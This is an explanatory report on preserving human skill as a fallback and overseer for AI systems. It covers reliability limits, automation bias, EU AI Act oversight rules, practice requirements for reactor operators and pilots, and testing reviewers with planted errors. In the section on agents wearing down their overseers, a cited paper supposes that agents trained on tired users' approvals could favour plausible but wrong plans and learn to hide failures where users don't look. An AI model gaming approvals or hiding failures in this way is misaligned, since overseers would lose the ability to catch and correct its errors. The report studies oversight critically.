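AI systems will almost certainly still fail sometimes. The evaluation group METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model completes in half its attempts. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the horizon of public models at up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers and found that horizons double about every 3.6 months.

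Succeeding half the time is not good enough for most jobs. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites an analysis in which Ord fitted a model to METR's earlier data that treats an AI as equally likely to fail in each hour of a task. If that model still applies, an AI that succeeds half the time on 27-hour tasks would be 99 percent reliable only on tasks of up to about 23 minutes (27 × log₂(1/0.99) = 0.39 hours). After another year of progress at the current pace, that limit would rise to about four hours.

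An organisation can also lose an AI system that works well, so better AI would not remove this risk. The supplier may go bankrupt, or a regulator may order a recall. The EU's AI Act defines a recall to include disabling a system that customers already have, according to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

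There is strong evidence that procedural and diagnostic skills fade without practice, and weaker evidence that hand-eye control does. Whether AI takes away that practice depends on how people use it. The Polish endoscopists still did many colonoscopies without AI, and the call-centre agents seem to have learned from the AI's suggestions.

The safeguard can also weaken while people's skills stay the same. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters used AI to help assess résumés. Recruiters given a better AI read the résumés less carefully and did worse than those given a deliberately imperfect one.

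### Whether people can improve on a stronger AI

It is harder to show that AI will need people to notice or repair its failures, because AI now does many tasks better than the people who would check it. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat skilled people on METR's coding and optimisation tasks. The models are weaker at judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

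Human checkers are least useful where answers are easy to verify, because a computer can often verify them. They are more useful on questions of judgement, but it is hard to tell whether a particular checker is good at answering those.

How good a checker has to be depends on the purpose of the oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three aims, each more demanding than the last. In a handover, a person takes over when the AI fails, and only has to do better than if no one took over. In error detection, the person has to recognise some of the AI's mistakes, which someone less accurate than the AI overall may still be able to do. In synergy, the person and the AI together have to do better than either would alone.

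A person and an AI working together often do worse than the better of the two would alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues. When the person was better than the AI, the two together outperformed the person alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the two together did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. Most of these experiments used older, simpler AI, and their results varied widely. But Goh and colleagues found a similar result when they tested diagnostic reasoning with GPT-4. Physicians scored 74 percent without it and 76 percent with it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent.

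A stronger AI is harder for a reviewer to improve on. Suppose an AI reads 1,000 scans and gets 80 wrong. A reviewer corrects half of the errors (40) but also wrongly overrules 5 percent of the 920 correct readings (46), leaving 86 errors. If the AI gets only 10 wrong, the same reviewer corrects 5 errors and adds about 50. To avoid increasing the number of errors in this second case, the reviewer would have to overrule no more than about 0.5 percent of the correct readings.

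This calculation treats every error as equally harmful. If a missed cancer does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, and the AI's errors are all missed cancers, the reviewer is worth having in both cases. A hospital could also have the reviewer send doubtful scans to a second expert instead of overruling the AI.

There is still a case for keeping people who can take over. During an outage, the hospital would lose GPT-4's 92 percent and would need to know whether it could still rely on the physicians' 74 percent. Their work without AI could get worse for years without anyone noticing, because the AI's results would be excellent.

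For some tasks, no amount of practice would enable people to oversee AI. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that oversight may sometimes be beyond human ability. The Iberian grid, for example, collapsed in about half a minute, so in the final moments only automatic protection could have acted in time.

### Skilled people who still miss errors

Even highly skilled people may be poor overseers. In 2022, Green surveyed 41 government policies that require people to oversee algorithms. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Green concluded that people are mostly unable to do what these policies require. The policies can then make a flawed system look legitimate and give the public a false sense of security.

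Experiments on automation bias support Green's doubts. In one by Dratsch and colleagues, radiologists read breast scans with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80 percent to between 20 and 45 percent when the suggestions were wrong. Experience reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. If hospitals only gave radiologists more practice, many would probably still follow bad advice.

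This objection is strong against relying on a reviewer who sees the AI's answer first and has little time to question it, but weaker against keeping skilled people for other purposes. The Ukrainian crews who restored power by hand, for example, did not have to judge a machine's advice. Outsiders have also caught serious problems that the responsible people missed. A developer who did not work on XZ Utils found its hidden flaw, and in 2003 a neighbouring utility phoned FirstEnergy about a line that had tripped. Both had their own evidence. Green's conclusion is therefore a reason to test whether overseers catch errors, and to give them information that does not come from the system they oversee.

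### A second AI as the reserve

A second AI could be a better reserve than a person. It does not lose skill between outages, and it could take over the full volume at once, whereas NATS staff could type in only 60 flight plans an hour. An organisation that already pays for one AI system may be able to keep another ready for much less than a team of experts would cost.

The two systems must not fail for the same reason. They may run on the same model or in the same data centre, and a regulator that recalled one might recall the other. An organisation can test for shared errors by running both systems on the same difficult cases and checking whether they fail together more often than expected by chance. It should also practise switching to the second system, because a backup that staff never use may have stopped working after an update.

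Shared weaknesses also matter for checking. Suppose an AI makes 100 errors, 30 of them from a gap in its training data that a second AI shares. The second AI catches none of those 30 but 95 percent of the other 70, or about 67 in all. A person who catches 60 percent of both kinds would catch only 60 alone. But if the person reviews the work after the second AI, only about 13 errors remain, whereas a third AI with the same gap would leave at least 30. The person helps, despite being the weaker checker overall, because they don't share the gap.

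Two AI systems can also disagree with no indication of which is wrong. A third system could settle the disagreement by majority vote if it is independent of the others. Otherwise, someone has to judge between them or choose the safer option.

AI may also help less expert people to judge. In an experiment by Khan and colleagues, cited in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, two capable models argued for opposing answers in front of weaker judges who lacked information the models had. The judges' accuracy rose from 60 to 88 percent. In other settings, the gains shrank or disappeared. Such help could reduce the skill that overseers need while AI is available, but it would be no use in an outage that also disabled the models providing it.

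### Skills that few people missed

People have given up many skills to machines without regretting it. Two meta-analyses, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, found that using calculators improved students' arithmetic and problem-solving. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* treats this as a reason not to assume that AI will erode skills, but notes that a calculator does the sums and leaves the reasoning to the student, while generative AI can do the reasoning too.

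The students in those studies were also still learning mathematics at school, so the results do not show what happens when people stop practising. A better explanation of why society can manage with less mental arithmetic is that calculators are cheap, simple and numerous. If one breaks, millions of others still work, and anyone can check a result on a second one. But if a single AI service that thousands of hospitals depend on failed, all of them could be affected at once.

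Losing a skill can also be harmless when the work can wait. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites research in which habitual users of satellite navigation had worse spatial memory, which also declined more steeply over three years. But a driver whose navigation fails can usually pull over and ask for directions, while the navigator of a ship in a narrow channel may not have time to get help.

### Agents that wear down their overseers

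In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) make the stronger claim that overseeing AI weakens the abilities that oversight depends on. An AI agent produces plans, reasoning and actions faster than its user can read them, and repeatedly asks for permission to continue. After many routine requests, the user starts approving them without looking closely. The user also does less of the underlying work, and so becomes worse at judging the agent's next plan.

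Mitchell and colleagues think this could affect the agents too. Developers may treat approvals as a sign of success when they train the next version. If tired users approve whatever reads well, training will favour plans that are easy to skim, even when they are wrong. An agent that could predict what its user would not inspect might also learn to hide its failures there.

The paper is a position paper with no new data, and the evidence for its claims varies.

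| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Developers take shortcuts when checking coding agents | Interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues; some developers assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests |
| Users prefer and trust AI that agrees with them | Research comparing more and less agreeable models |
| Repeated approvals dull people's attention | Largely users' own accounts |
| Long use of AI weakens skills | Other researchers' studies, including the disputed Polish colonoscopy study |
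| Writing with AI reduces connectivity in the brain | A study of 54 people, whose analysis a published comment disputes |
| Training on careless approvals makes agents harder to oversee | None; the paper calls this loop "potential" |

The paper makes a good case that people often check agents poorly, but its case that overseeing agents does people lasting damage is weak. None of the evidence it describes comes from testing the same overseers before and after months of supervising agents. The paper also treats inattention, automation bias and lost skill as parts of one decline, although a tired reviewer may recover overnight, while one who has lost the skill will not. In the trials of AI assistance, people who asked the AI for explanations tended to learn more than those who left the work to it. Overseers who investigate an agent's decisions might therefore maintain or improve their skill.

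Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, whereas an agent asks them to authorise actions while it is still working. They add that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. Both points are reasons to expect slow adaptation, but they don't show that people will fail to adapt.

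Another objection is that AI whose goals match people's will not need overseers. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has yet shown that such AI is possible, and that regulations now require human oversight. The first reply is better, because a legal requirement does not show that oversight works.

### What the EU AI Act asks of overseers

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, including some used in hiring, credit scoring and medicine. *Article 14*, on the European Commission's website, requires providers to design these systems so that overseers can understand a system's limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The design must also help overseers remain aware of automation bias. However, awareness is weak protection against this bias, which neither training nor instructions prevented in research that Gan and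 Gan cite.

*Article 26*, also on the European Commission's website, requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to support them. The organisations must also suspend a system if they have reason to think it presents a risk, but the article does not require them to be able to do the work without it.

Neither article specifies how much competence is necessary or requires recent practice. A hospital could assign a skilled radiologist to oversee its AI, and if that radiologist then did nothing but approve AI reports for ten years, the hospital would not clearly have broken either rule. Gan and Gan point out that the Act also doesn't specify how overseers should keep their competence when AI does the routine work, or how anyone should verify it for a period when the AI is unavailable.

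The two articles set a minimum number of people only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. Adding people does not always add more of the scarcest skill. Gan and Gan cite ICLR, an AI research conference where submissions rose by 60 percent between 2024 and 2025. The number of reviewers more than doubled, but the number of area chairs, who weigh the reviews and help make the decisions, rose by only 32 percent. As a result, each chair handled about 14 papers instead of 12.

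Regulators have not settled how to test compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes options ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments that test whether oversight works. A checklist could confirm that an overseer had attended a course, but showing that the overseer could still catch errors would take an experiment.

Neither article applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The start date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems the Act lists by use, such as hiring software, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those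 intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private clinic that installs a diagnostic system in early 2028 might therefore have no duties under Article 26 for years.

Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that only one, on quality management, had appeared by then. The Commission must also write guidelines on applying both articles, and those guidelines could specify how much recent practice counts as competence.

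A separate duty to promote "AI literacy" already applies, but the amendment weakened it. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level, according to *AI literacy*, guidance from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. Understanding AI, even well, also does not give someone the skill to read a scan.

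### Services that can stop and services that cannot

Article 14 says that overseers should be able to halt a system "in a safe state". An employer can easily do this with an AI that sorts job applications, because the applications can wait. But if an AI that sends out ambulances halts, people keep calling for help, so stopping it is safe only if someone can take over at once.

An organisation can compare how long a service can safely wait with how long it would take to restore the AI or bring in a replacement. If the service can wait longer than that, the organisation does not need people who can do the work themselves. The times in this table are invented.

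| Service and failure | Can safely wait | Time to restore or replace the AI | People needed as a fallback? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting job applications, software fault | 3 weeks | 2 days | No |
| Payroll, software fault | 3 days | 1 day | No |
| Payroll, supplier withdraws the product | 3 days | 4 months | Yes, within 3 days |
| Sending out ambulances, software fault | 1 minute | 3 hours | Yes, on every shift |

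Payroll appears twice because the answer depends on the type of failure as well as the service. An office that can easily cope with a one-day fault may be helpless if the supplier withdraws the product.

Many services can also stop only part of their work. NATS kept aircraft on the ground until its staff could handle the flights by hand. An ambulance service could use its few experienced dispatchers for life-threatening calls and ask other callers to wait. It would then need fewer people, but they would have to be good at the hardest cases.

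Even a service that can stop safely needs some way to detect errors. An AI that rejects good job applicants could do so for months if nobody notices, even though the employer could switch it off at any time. Sometimes the results are enough to reveal errors. For example, anyone can compare a forecast of electricity demand with actual demand the next day. But a missed cancer may not become apparent for years, so a hospital needs skilled people, or an independent AI, to re-examine some of the scans.

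Work can also continue after the checking has stopped. Gan and Gan note that a program can compile into runnable code even when the scanner that looks for flaws has failed to analyse it. A company can avoid the danger by holding back new versions until the scanner works again. But if a new version fixes a flaw that attackers are already exploiting, waiting is dangerous too, and the company needs someone who can check the code without the scanner.

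The case for keeping human skill is strongest where a service cannot wait, people can do the work well enough to prevent serious harm, and no independent machine could take over. If neither people nor another machine could take over in time, training more experts would not help. The organisation would instead have to give the AI a smaller role, so that its failure would not stop the whole service.

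## Ways to keep skill in reserve and how well they work

An organisation that needs people as a fallback has to keep them able to do the work while AI does most of it. Most methods for this are older than AI. It is hard to tell whether they work, because recording that someone worked a shift or attended a course is much easier than finding out whether that person could still do the job.

### Minimum practice for reactor operators and pilots

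US federal regulations (eCFR) require nuclear reactor operators to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to keep an active licence. This is 56 or 60 hours, about a ninth of a full-time job, so the rule mainly affects licence holders who spend most of their time on other work. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours of shift work under a qualified operator's direction, including a tour of the whole plant, before returning.

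Ordinary shifts keep operators familiar with the plant but give them almost no practice at handling emergencies. In an emergency, operators must remember procedures and diagnose faults, and these are the skills that fade fastest. The rule also does not specify how much an operator must do by hand, so if AI took over most of the control work, operators might meet the minimum by watching it.

A separate rule covers emergencies. Every operator must pass an operating test each year, and a written exam as part of a training programme that restarts at least every two years. The standard programme lists 27 situations to practise, on a simulator if necessary. Operators practise 12 of them every year, including loss of coolant and loss of electrical power, and the other 15 every two years, including failures of instruments and automatic controls.

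Two years may be too long between practice sessions. In the largest meta-analysis of forgetting, people had lost half of their gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months without practice. At that rate, someone would lose nearly three-quarters of those gains in a year and more than 90 percent in two. Reactor operators probably do better, because they have practised the same emergencies many times.

The rules also allow some weaker forms of practice. A plant can simulate an emergency by having operators only discuss what they would do at the real control panel. It can also replace the standard list with a programme based on its own analysis of the job, if the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) approves. Plants usually give the tests themselves, although the NRC can ask for copies or give its own. Plants must keep each operator's answers and results until the operator renews the licence. Researchers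 could compare the records of operators who work only the minimum 56 hours a quarter with those of full-time operators to see whether the minimum is enough for the skills tested.

The main burden is presumably the time operators spend in training. For paperwork alone, the NRC estimates 171,299 hours a year across 94 respondents, according to PolicyRisk's *NRC Renews Nuclear License Paperwork*. That is about 1,800 hours each, or roughly one full-time job. The estimate covers all the licensing rules for operators.

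These rules may soon change. gHale (2026), in *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*, reports that the NRC wants more flexibility in licensing control-room staff and less routine record-keeping, but does not mention the shift minimum. If plants kept fewer test results, it would be harder to tell whether operators' practice was working.

Airline pilots have a much smaller requirement. According to eCFR's *Pilot qualification*, they must have made three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days. They can do all of them in an approved simulator, and the rule does not require them to fly by hand. Pilots who miss the minimum must make three more under a check pilot's supervision, including a take-off with a simulated engine failure. This rule does not require pilots who stay current to practise that emergency, although other rules require both groups to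 be tested on it. Relief pilots on international flights routinely use a simulator to become current again, according to Flying's *Do airline crews have the same recency requirements as GA pilots?*

Requiring three landings in 90 days seems too little to preserve precise hand flying. The long-haul captains in Haslbeck and colleagues' simulator study had made about three landings in the previous month, yet about a quarter failed to meet licensing standards. The rule also does little for navigation and diagnosis, which the 747 pilots struggled with more than hand flying.

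Gan and Gan suggest adapting the reactor rules to people who check work alongside AI. Each reviewer would check a minimum number of cases without AI, take regular tests on cases with known answers, and work under supervision after falling below the minimum. The organisation would set the minimum according to the share of errors it needs people to catch. For example, if reviewers who checked 50 cases a quarter without AI kept failing the test, the minimum would need to be higher than 50.

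### Simulators and drills

Simulators let people practise very rare events without putting anyone at risk. Gan and Gan cite a 2011 meta-analysis by McGaghie and colleagues, which found that simulation with deliberate practice taught specific medical skills better than traditional clinical training. Deliberate practice means repeating a task with a clear goal and feedback on each attempt, so the result only weakly supports an annual drill in which a group follows the plan without individual feedback. It is also better evidence about learning a skill than about keeping one for years.

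Exercises may not cover the range of cases that people used to meet in routine work. A thousand ordinary scans contain oddities that nobody would think to put in an exercise. Rare failures are even harder to cover because, as Bainbridge noted, nobody can simulate a fault they have not imagined. Training in puzzling instrument readings did not seem to help the 747 pilots.

Varying the faults might help, but if training hours are fixed, operators would practise each one less. Training departments could test this by giving some operators the same few faults every year and others a different set each time, then testing both groups on one familiar fault and one that neither had practised.

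### Holding back the AI in ordinary work

Ordinary work can also provide the practice if people do some of it without AI. *Managing the Human Fallback* lists several ways to arrange this, including banning AI in some settings, requiring people to handle a minimum number of cases unaided before they get access to it, and having them commit to a judgement before they consult it. The oil company Shell, for example, requires early-career employees to frame a problem before using AI.

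AI-free days are simple to organise but can harm patients or customers. A clinic that switched the AI off for 100 patients would find adenomas in eight fewer of them, based on the colonoscopy trials that Zhou cites. It is also unclear how much unaided work is enough to preserve a skill.

Requiring people to complete a set number of cases without AI before they can use it is meant to prevent never-skilling, as is Caosun and Aral's proposal to withhold AI from juniors. A test would be a better condition than a number of cases, because people learn at different speeds. The requirement also doesn't maintain skill after access is granted. A doctor who reads 200 scans alone to earn access, and never reads another alone, will still get out of practice.

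Having practitioners commit to a judgement before they see the AI's looks more promising for work that AI can check afterwards. A radiologist, for example, records a reading, then sees the AI's and makes a final decision. The patient benefits from both readings, and the radiologist keeps practising. In a 2021 paper that Gan and Gan cite, Buçinca and colleagues reported that "cognitive forcing functions", which make people think before they accept an AI's advice, can reduce overreliance on it. That is evidence about automation bias. To show that such designs also preserve skill, researchers would have to test people without AI months later.

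The closest evidence on skill comes from the trials with students. Bastani and colleagues' tutor, which withheld solutions, did much less harm than the ordinary chatbot. Most of the tools in the 19-university trial required an attempt before giving an answer. But neither trial isolated the effect of requiring an attempt first.

The main drawback of having practitioners do some work without AI is the extra time it takes. Suppose a radiologist takes 6 minutes to read a scan with AI, and 11 minutes to read it alone and then compare the result with the AI's. If the software randomly chose one scan in ten to be read alone first, the average would rise from 6 to 6.5 minutes. A radiologist who reads 5,000 scans a year would read 500 of them this way.

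The hospital can also compare the recorded first readings with the correct diagnoses, once it learns them, to see how well its radiologists do on real cases. But radiologists may try less hard on a first reading if they know the AI will read the case next, so the hospital would still need to test them occasionally without the AI.

### Testing people with planted errors

Real errors are often too rare to provide a good test of whether people can still find them. Gan and Gan propose planting known errors in work that someone has already verified, then asking people to find them without AI. For example, an organisation could check the skills of people who review AI-written research by planting a sign error or an unsuitable statistical test. The results apply only to the kinds of error that were planted.

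The test must also include work without errors, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error. It should use the kind of cases reviewers would face in an outage. If the checker fails because the work has changed, those cases will be unfamiliar, and a test on familiar ones would overestimate the reviewers' ability.

Such tests can show how far people are from a target. In Gan and Gan's model, the organisation with the intermediate checker has a human capability of 2.46 when an outage begins, which is enough to catch half of the errors with false alarms on 5 percent of sound work. To catch 90 percent at the same false-alarm rate, it would need a capability of 8.31. If it could tolerate false alarms on 20 percent of sound work, 4.26 would be enough.

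A test with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases can distinguish those two levels of detection. But by the standard formula for sampling error, the organisation would need about 7,000 faulty and 7,000 sound cases in each of two tests to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the loss from one period without practice. It could reach that number by testing 70 people on 100 cases of each kind. After five periods without practice, the loss would be about 1.4 and roughly 400 cases of each kind would be enough, but the organisation would already have lost more than half of its reserve.

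Adding sound cases is an easy way to make a test more precise, because nobody has to plant errors in them. Using 400 sound cases instead of 100 reduces the uncertainty in the reviewers' sensitivity score by about a third.

Repeated tests can also make skill appear to fade faster than it does, because chance errors weaken the correlation between successive scores. Gan and Gan would correct for this by scoring two halves of each test separately. They would also test the checker alone on new cases from current work, which could reveal a drop in its accuracy before anyone declared an outage.

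In the proposed staggered rollout, neighbouring teams would get the tool at the same time, so that people who had it did not influence colleagues still waiting for it. The analysis would account for the date of each test, because other changes over the same months could look like effects of the tool. Studying real outages would be less reliable, because a difficult change in the work can cause both an outage and more errors.

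The study's results could also weaken the case for worrying about lost skill. If people practised less but did just as well without the tool, skill would last longer than assumed in the model. If a little training prevented the decline, the organisation could rely heavily on the tool and still have people able to do the work without it.

### Spreading knowledge to more people

An organisation that depends on one or two experts also needs other people to learn what those experts know. Written instructions are the cheapest way to teach this, and they suit procedures, which people forget quickly. They are less useful for tacit knowledge, and people can still make mistakes with the instructions in front of them, as some of the 747 pilots did.

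In paired work, a less experienced person works beside an expert and can learn things that the expert would struggle to write down. The organisation pays two people for one job, and gets little in return if the learner only watches. A manager could check what the learner has picked up by giving them a fault to fix while the expert is out of the room.

Rotating a scarce task among several people leaves each of them with less practice. Suppose AI leaves 200 cases a quarter for people to handle unaided, and each person needs 50 to stay in practice. The organisation can then keep four people in practice. If it spreads the cases over ten people, each gets 20, and it may end up with nobody who can do the job well. Simulated cases would let it keep more people in practice.

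Several organisations can share a pool of experts if they are unlikely to need help at the same time. Suppose each of ten hospitals needs two experts whenever its AI fails, which happens on 1 percent of days. If each hospital kept its own experts, they would need 20 in total. If the failures are independent, a shared pool of four would be too small on only about one day in 9,000. But if all ten hospitals use the same AI service and it fails, they will need all 20 experts at once.

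Retired experts can teach, and can help in an emergency if they have kept up with the system and stayed in practice. Licensing rules may limit how far sites can rely on retired experts or share experts with each other. According to eCFR, a US reactor operator's licence covers only one facility and ends when the operator stops working for the company that runs it. Plants therefore cannot freely lend each other operators, and a retired operator could advise but not run the reactor.

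The Finnish accounting firm used several methods at once to relearn its work, so its recovery does not show which helped most. Whichever method an organisation chooses, it should test the learners. The firm had not done this when it relied on one accountant to teach the others.

### A protocol for deciding which roles to keep

A company can also decide not to automate a role. *When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026) proposes a protocol for this decision, developed at an AI laboratory of the bank Santander. An analyst fills in a form about the role, and formulas turn the answers into risk scores from 0 to 1. The role then goes through five checks in order.

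| Check | Passes if | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Savings from automation | At least 15% | Keep the human role |
| Loss of tacit knowledge | Below 0.70 | Keep the human role |
| Loss of resilience | Below 0.70 | Keep the human role |
| Regulatory risk | Below 0.70 | AI does the work and a person supervises |
| Loss of trust | Below 0.70 | AI assists and a person decides |

If a role passes all five, the company automates it when the weighted average of the four risks is below 0.60. At 0.60 or above, a person supervises the AI. In the paper's invented examples, the company automates invoice entry but keeps the senior staff who review major software designs. The review role scores 0.80 for tacit knowledge because most cases are exceptions, the work takes ten years of experience, and only a few people have the knowledge.

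The protocol gives surprisingly little weight to dependence on a few experts. The analyst records whether the knowledge is concentrated, but a "yes" raises the tacit-knowledge score by only about 0.03 under the paper's formulas. One of the resilience formulas also seems backwards. It makes automating a role look safer, by about 0.17, if the people in that role currently detect new kinds of threat. A company would especially miss those people.

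The protocol also has a warning for whole processes, which applies when automated steps take up at least 80 percent of the working time, unless regulations require a person to be involved in at least one step. A loan process with five equally long steps would therefore avoid the warning if regulations required a person to supervise one of them, even if that person could not do any of the five unaided.

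Staff at the laboratory chose the weights by consensus. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues are comparing the protocol's decisions with the results of past automation but have no findings yet. They have not measured whether two analysts would describe the same role in the same way, and they acknowledge that a company could adjust the settings to justify cuts it already wanted to make. For now, the protocol is more useful as a list of questions than as a way to calculate a decision.

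Keeping a whole role for people is also an expensive way to preserve a skill. In the examples, AI would halve the cost of each case, so work that costs 100 with people would cost 50 with AI. Giving people a tenth of the cases would raise that to 55 and might be enough to keep a few of them in practice.

### Who would pay for the practice

An organisation pays for practice now, but the benefit comes only if something fails later, and it may go to somebody else. Workers can take general skills to another employer, and customers may bear much of the harm from a failure. In Gan and Gan's simulation, an organisation with the intermediate checker never invests in skill if it bears less than about 6 percent of the harm from its errors. If outages are rarer but longer, that threshold falls to 3.4 percent, because skill is worth more once the checker has failed.

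Such organisations would also have more reason to resist a minimum standard. If a regulator required staff to be able to catch at least half the errors during any outage, an organisation that bears 30 percent of the harm would face extra costs with any of the three checkers, not only the best one.

The nuclear rules reduce both problems. Every plant has to meet them, so none can undercut the others by skipping practice. A licence covers only one facility, so another plant cannot hire a trained operator and put them straight to work. This makes the plant that pays for the training more likely to keep the benefit.

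In other trades, customers could require practice in their contracts, insurers could offer discounts for it, or governments could subsidise skills that a whole profession needs. Each would need a way to check whether their money was maintaining skill. An insurer, for example, would do better to base a hospital's discount on test results than on the number of AI-free days, which would show only that staff had taken part.

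Even then, the organisation may not consider the expense worthwhile. Even if a system specialist on site at all hours could have prevented the whole loss from the 2023 failure at NATS, this cover would be worth the money only if such a failure would otherwise happen at least once every four to nine years, depending on which cost estimates are right. Airlines and passengers bore much of the loss, so NATS would be paying mainly to protect other people.
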